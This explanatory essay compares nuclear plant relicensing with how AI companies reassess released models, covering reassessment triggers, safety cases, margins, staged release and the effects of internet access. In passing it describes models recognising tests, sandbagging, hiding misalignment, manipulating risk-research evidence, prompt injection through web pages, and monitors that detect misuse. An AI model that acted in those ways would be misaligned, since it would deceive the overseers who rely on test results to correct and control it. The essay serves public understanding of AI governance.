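Regular reviews can leave a wrong assumption uncorrected. Japan had ten-year safety reviews before 2011. In February of that year, its regulator approved another ten years of operation for Fukushima Daiichi 1 after considering how the plant had aged. About a month later, a tsunami flooded the site, and the reactor's fuel melted. The tsunami was much higher than the plant's design allowed for.

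## Comparison with reassessing AI models after release

AI companies also have to decide when old safety evidence no longer covers a changed product, but every few months rather than every few decades. Before release, a company tests, for example, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. After release, the company keeps changing the model, and people find new ways to use it. The companies don't describe their rules in nuclear terms, so the parallels with reactors are an interpretation.

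### How a released model changes

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training. Further training after release changes the weights, and it can add abilities or make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request. A company may also distill a model, which means training a smaller one to imitate it.

Other changes do not alter the weights. Users learn to write better prompts, or to ask for several answers and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts, and the user can recognize a correct solution, ten independent attempts will produce at least one about 65 percent of the time. Programmers also build scaffolding, software that runs the model repeatedly, stores its notes and feeds back the results of its actions. The company can connect the model to tools such as a web browser, let it work longer without supervision,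 or offer it to new customers.

Small improvements in a model's accuracy at each step matter more in longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It will finish a 100-step task in about 37 percent of attempts. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 percent, it will finish about 90 percent of them, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point.

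Giving a model more tools or letting it run longer is more like a power uprate than aging, because the model stays the same while the demands on its safeguards rise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly accounts for this by treating any one measurement of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling."

### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework for the most severe risks. A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets a California law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

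| Framework | Events that trigger an assessment | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed in public; a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A new frontier model; a substantially more capable agent; a significant change in how people can use an existing model; an update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability | No fixed interval |
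| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting a model's risks | A decision every 6 months on whether to update the model's report |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2. A Risk Report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

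The policy used to have numerical triggers. From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic said led teams to run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a similar goal of testing again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

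A model may need a new assessment under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it, releases its weights or adds significant new features. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

For models covered by EU law, OpenAI gives three examples of what could undermine an earlier conclusion: further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. The six-month check applies only to its most capable models. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

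The last exception makes sense if customers switch quickly. But once the new model comes out, the old one may no longer be among the most capable, so it could stay in use without another scheduled check. Reactor owners have postponed capsule tests in a similar way.

The EU Code also calls for companies to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed part of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around. OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figure. As an example, it says it has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

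### The written case and its claims

The nearest equivalent of a reactor's licensing basis is the set of documents that explain why a company considers a model safe enough. A system card describes the tests and safeguards at release. A safety case goes further and sets out an argument, with evidence for each step.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this second form. Its assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The third is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and is still unknown to Anthropic.

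This format makes it easier to see what an update affects. If Anthropic retrained a model, it would have to recheck any claim about the training process, but its experience with earlier models would not change.

Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the covered models' own training, and tests of their behavior. It rates the problem as "unlikely" based on two of the arguments and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, but "very unlikely" overall. Combining them this way is reasonable if the four arguments are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. But if models can hide misalignment from Anthropic's tests, both the record of earlier models and the results for the current ones would look better than they should. Risk analysts face the same problem when a single mistake can disable two backup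 pumps.

An AI company's documents also bind it less tightly than a license binds a reactor owner. Anthropic promises to follow the practices it describes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. A reactor owner must generally get permission before departing from its license.

### Updates that skip the tests

Under 10 CFR 50.59, plant owners decide for themselves which changes need the NRC's approval. OpenAI makes a comparable decision about which model updates need new tests. If a model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for dangerous abilities, versions that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly. In unclear cases, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the company's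 Preparedness Framework applies.

This saves work on updates that really are minor. But OpenAI may not know an update has produced an unexpectedly large gain until it tests the new version. Its lighter tests can help, and the company says it may run them when it releases an updated model, to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. San Onofre's owner had no such check on its judgment about the new steam generators.

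Small gains can also add up. Suppose a model scores 70 on a test where 100 marks the danger threshold, and each update raises its score by 5 percent. No single update looks significant, but the seventh brings the score to 98 and the eighth to 103. Testers who compare each version only with the previous one may never see a reason for a full assessment. The NRC expects owners' risk models to include earlier changes for this reason. OpenAI partly addresses the problem in its EU rules by considering whether a model's abilities have changed since the last update to its report.

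The two systems also differ in what outsiders can check. Reactor owners must keep a record of each 50.59 evaluation, and NRC inspectors review a sample. OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments, so the public will not usually learn which smaller updates OpenAI released without running the tests.

### Claims that expire

A reactor's time-limited analyses assume a set number of years, while the conclusions of an AI assessment more often depend on conditions such as the tools a model has or the best known way of prompting it. Those conclusions expire when a condition changes, which could happen the day after release. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. This is similar to the NRC's requirement that plant owners find and list their time-limited analyses, but people outside OpenAI may not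 check whether its list is complete.

The three ways of dealing with a time-limited analysis also apply to AI models. A company can show that the old conclusion covers the new conditions, repeat the assessment, or manage the risk with monitoring and restrictions. The third option requires ongoing resources. Constantin estimates the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing.

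Claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous go out of date most predictably, because companies are trying to make their models stronger. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its then-current threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic (2026) also said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model that did not rely only on the claim that the model was below the threshold.

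On November 10, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, which it had revised in the meantime. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. According to the system card for its newest model, dated a day before the filing, the model itself does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

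Reactor vessels provide a good precedent for acting on forecasts, since their owners project embrittlement decades ahead. However, one of Anthropic's safeguards depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. The company must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers such a model and is significantly redacted. Meeting the threshold on forecasts alone may not trigger that review.

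### Staged release and stepwise power increases

AI companies can release a model in stages, much as Vermont Yankee's operators raised power in steps. They may start with employees, then add selected customers and finally everyone. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

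OpenAI has something like Vermont Yankee's limit curve for testing before release. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds," scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's framework sets no comparable scores for expanding access from a small group of users to a larger one.

A small release is also unlikely to reveal rare misuse. When operators raise a reactor's power, the steam dryer is under the higher load at once, even if the damage takes months. But if one user in 100,000 would try to misuse a model dangerously, a trial with 1,000 ordinary users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. With a million users, the company should expect about ten. Companies therefore hire testers to attack a model, which is more like testing a mockup of a steam generator than running the plant.

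An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers or remove a tool. Once it has published the model's weights, though, anyone can keep a copy, so publishing them is even harder to reverse than San Onofre's replacement of its steam generators.

### A model that gains internet access

Suppose a company tests a model that can only read and write text in a conversation. Six months after release, the company connects it to the internet. Comparing the model's weights before and after would show no difference, but many of the original conclusions depended on the model having no internet access.

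| Earlier conclusion | What internet access changes | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act outside the conversation | It can send requests to other computers | Withdraw the claim and make a new case based on permissions, blocking and monitoring |
| It gives a beginner little help with biological weapons | It can look up what it doesn't know and contact suppliers | Repeat the tests with search and ordering tools |
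| It cannot break into well-protected networks | It can download tools and reach real targets | Repeat the tests with full tools, on an isolated copy of a network |
| It cannot complete long tasks alone | It can find instructions and use outside services when it gets stuck | Repeat the long tasks with a browser |
| It reliably refuses harmful requests | Web pages can contain hidden instructions | Attack the safeguards through web pages as well as users' messages |
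| Monitors catch misuse in time | Harm can occur in the middle of a run | Measure how fast monitors detect and stop an action |
| Its test scores reflect its own abilities | It may find the answers, or a description of the test, online | Use unpublished questions and check which pages it opened |

The first conclusion no longer holds. OpenAI lists "system architecture" among the possible arguments that a misaligned model can't cause harm, meaning that the model lacks the output channels it would need. Internet access gives it one. The other conclusions may still be true, but the old tests can no longer show that.

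Some earlier evidence still applies because the weights are the same, including tests of what the model knows without tools and records of how the company trained it. Some companies will also have done part of the new work in advance. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons already examine how well a model can use tools, for example to order materials over the internet.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this change would probably count as a significant new feature and require a new assessment if it made the old report inapplicable. OpenAI's EU rules would require an updated report if the integration materially increased the risk. Anthropic's trigger for a public release depends on whether the model is significantly more capable than those already analyzed, and the policy does not specify whether a new tool counts. If Anthropic decided that it did not, the company would not have to cover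 the change until the next Risk Report. In the worst case, Anthropic would make the change just after one report's coverage date, publish that report 30 days later and publish the next one six months after that, so the new access could go about seven months before a Risk Report had to cover it.

The company could also add access in steps, starting with a saved copy of the web, then letting the model read live pages, then fill in forms and log in to accounts, and only later spend money. Each step would affect different rows of the table. If the company wrote down beforehand which results would make it stop, the steps would work much like Vermont Yankee's hold points.

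### No agreed unit of margin

For a reactor's fuel cladding, the load, the acceptance limit and the point of failure are all temperatures, so an engineer can subtract one from another. AI companies have no such common scale. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological risk if it gives a beginner "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Testers can argue about whether a model has reached that threshold, but they can't calculate how far below it the model is.

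Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still that far from a dangerous level. The current policy gives an example in which computing power and training efficiency each triple in a year, which increases effective compute ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, the buffer would last about five months.

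Even this figure measured a model's inputs rather than its capabilities. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic said that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. The company dropped the number that month, adding that the science was not yet mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

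When a company can't rule out that a model is dangerous, treating it as dangerous, as OpenAI has done, is a sensible substitute for measuring the margin. This has the same effect as a stricter acceptance limit, but it doesn't show how much margin remains below the limit or how much of it the next update will use.

### Tests that miss an ability

Reactor analysts usually try to overestimate the load, while AI testers tend to underestimate what a model can do because they may not have found the best prompt or the right tools. Anthropic admitted that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated a model.

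More testing can change a developer's assessment of a model within weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the higher of its two thresholds. By September 1, after further evaluations, it had concluded that Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company says the model has this ability "with the right tools and access," so a test with poorer tools might not have revealed it.

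An AI model may recognize a test and behave differently in it, a problem that doesn't arise with samples of vessel steel. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for the related problem of a model performing differently in tests than in real use. It plans to find a testing method that overcomes the behavior, or else to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

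An AI model may affect the evidence used to reassess it, a problem with no good nuclear equivalent. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that companies would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated key evidence. FirstEnergy misled the NRC about Davis-Besse, but anyone who cleared away the boric acid could see the hole in the corroded steel.

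In Anthropic's August report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude. Using one CROSSFLOW meter to calibrate another had the same weakness.

### Limits that companies set and change themselves

The NRC's limit on cladding temperature has not changed in half a century, and plant owners cannot alter it. AI companies write their own thresholds and revise them often. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The company revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July.

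There are legitimate reasons for this. Anthropic says that the research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize," and keeping a badly drafted rule for 50 years would not make a company safer. The embrittlement formula from 1988, still in use, shows the problem with revising too slowly. But a company may also rewrite a limit just as its models approach it. Anthropic publishes each new version and a record of the changes, so outsiders can at least look for this. Its board must also approve the changes.

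OpenAI had not finished its rules for the Critical level when Astra approached it. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A reactor owner, by contrast, knows the acceptance limits before applying for an uprate.

Competition also affects the limits. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, finds that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing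 that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

That argument has some force for AI, where another company's model could cause the same catastrophe, but it would make no sense for reactors. A weak reactor vessel in one state doesn't justify a weaker one in another, and the NRC can hold every owner to its rules at the same time.

### Arguments over nuclear regulation as a model

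In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would probably need oversight by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits.

Anthropic's chief executive has since outlined a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposed law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit how fast companies may advance, and place evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. They resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at each operating plant, but the inspectors represent a regulator that can order a shutdown.

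Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue against this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose licensing and other limits on who can build powerful AI, partly because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. They also think such limits would concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more fragile. A regulator cannot track every copy of a model whose weights are public the way it can track 94 stationary reactors.

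Their objection is strongest against rules meant to stop AI from spreading. It applies less to whether a company should reassess its own model after changing it, because doing so doesn't limit who else may build one. Anthropic has a different objection, which is to detailed rules themselves. It used to list the controls that future models would need, but it came to find such lists "overly rigid" and now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. The NRC's July 2026 proposal moves in a similar direction, but the agency has decades of operating data and its own staff to judge whether an owner's argument is good. Anthropic says that AI does not yet have well-established organizations or procedures for reviewing reports like its own.
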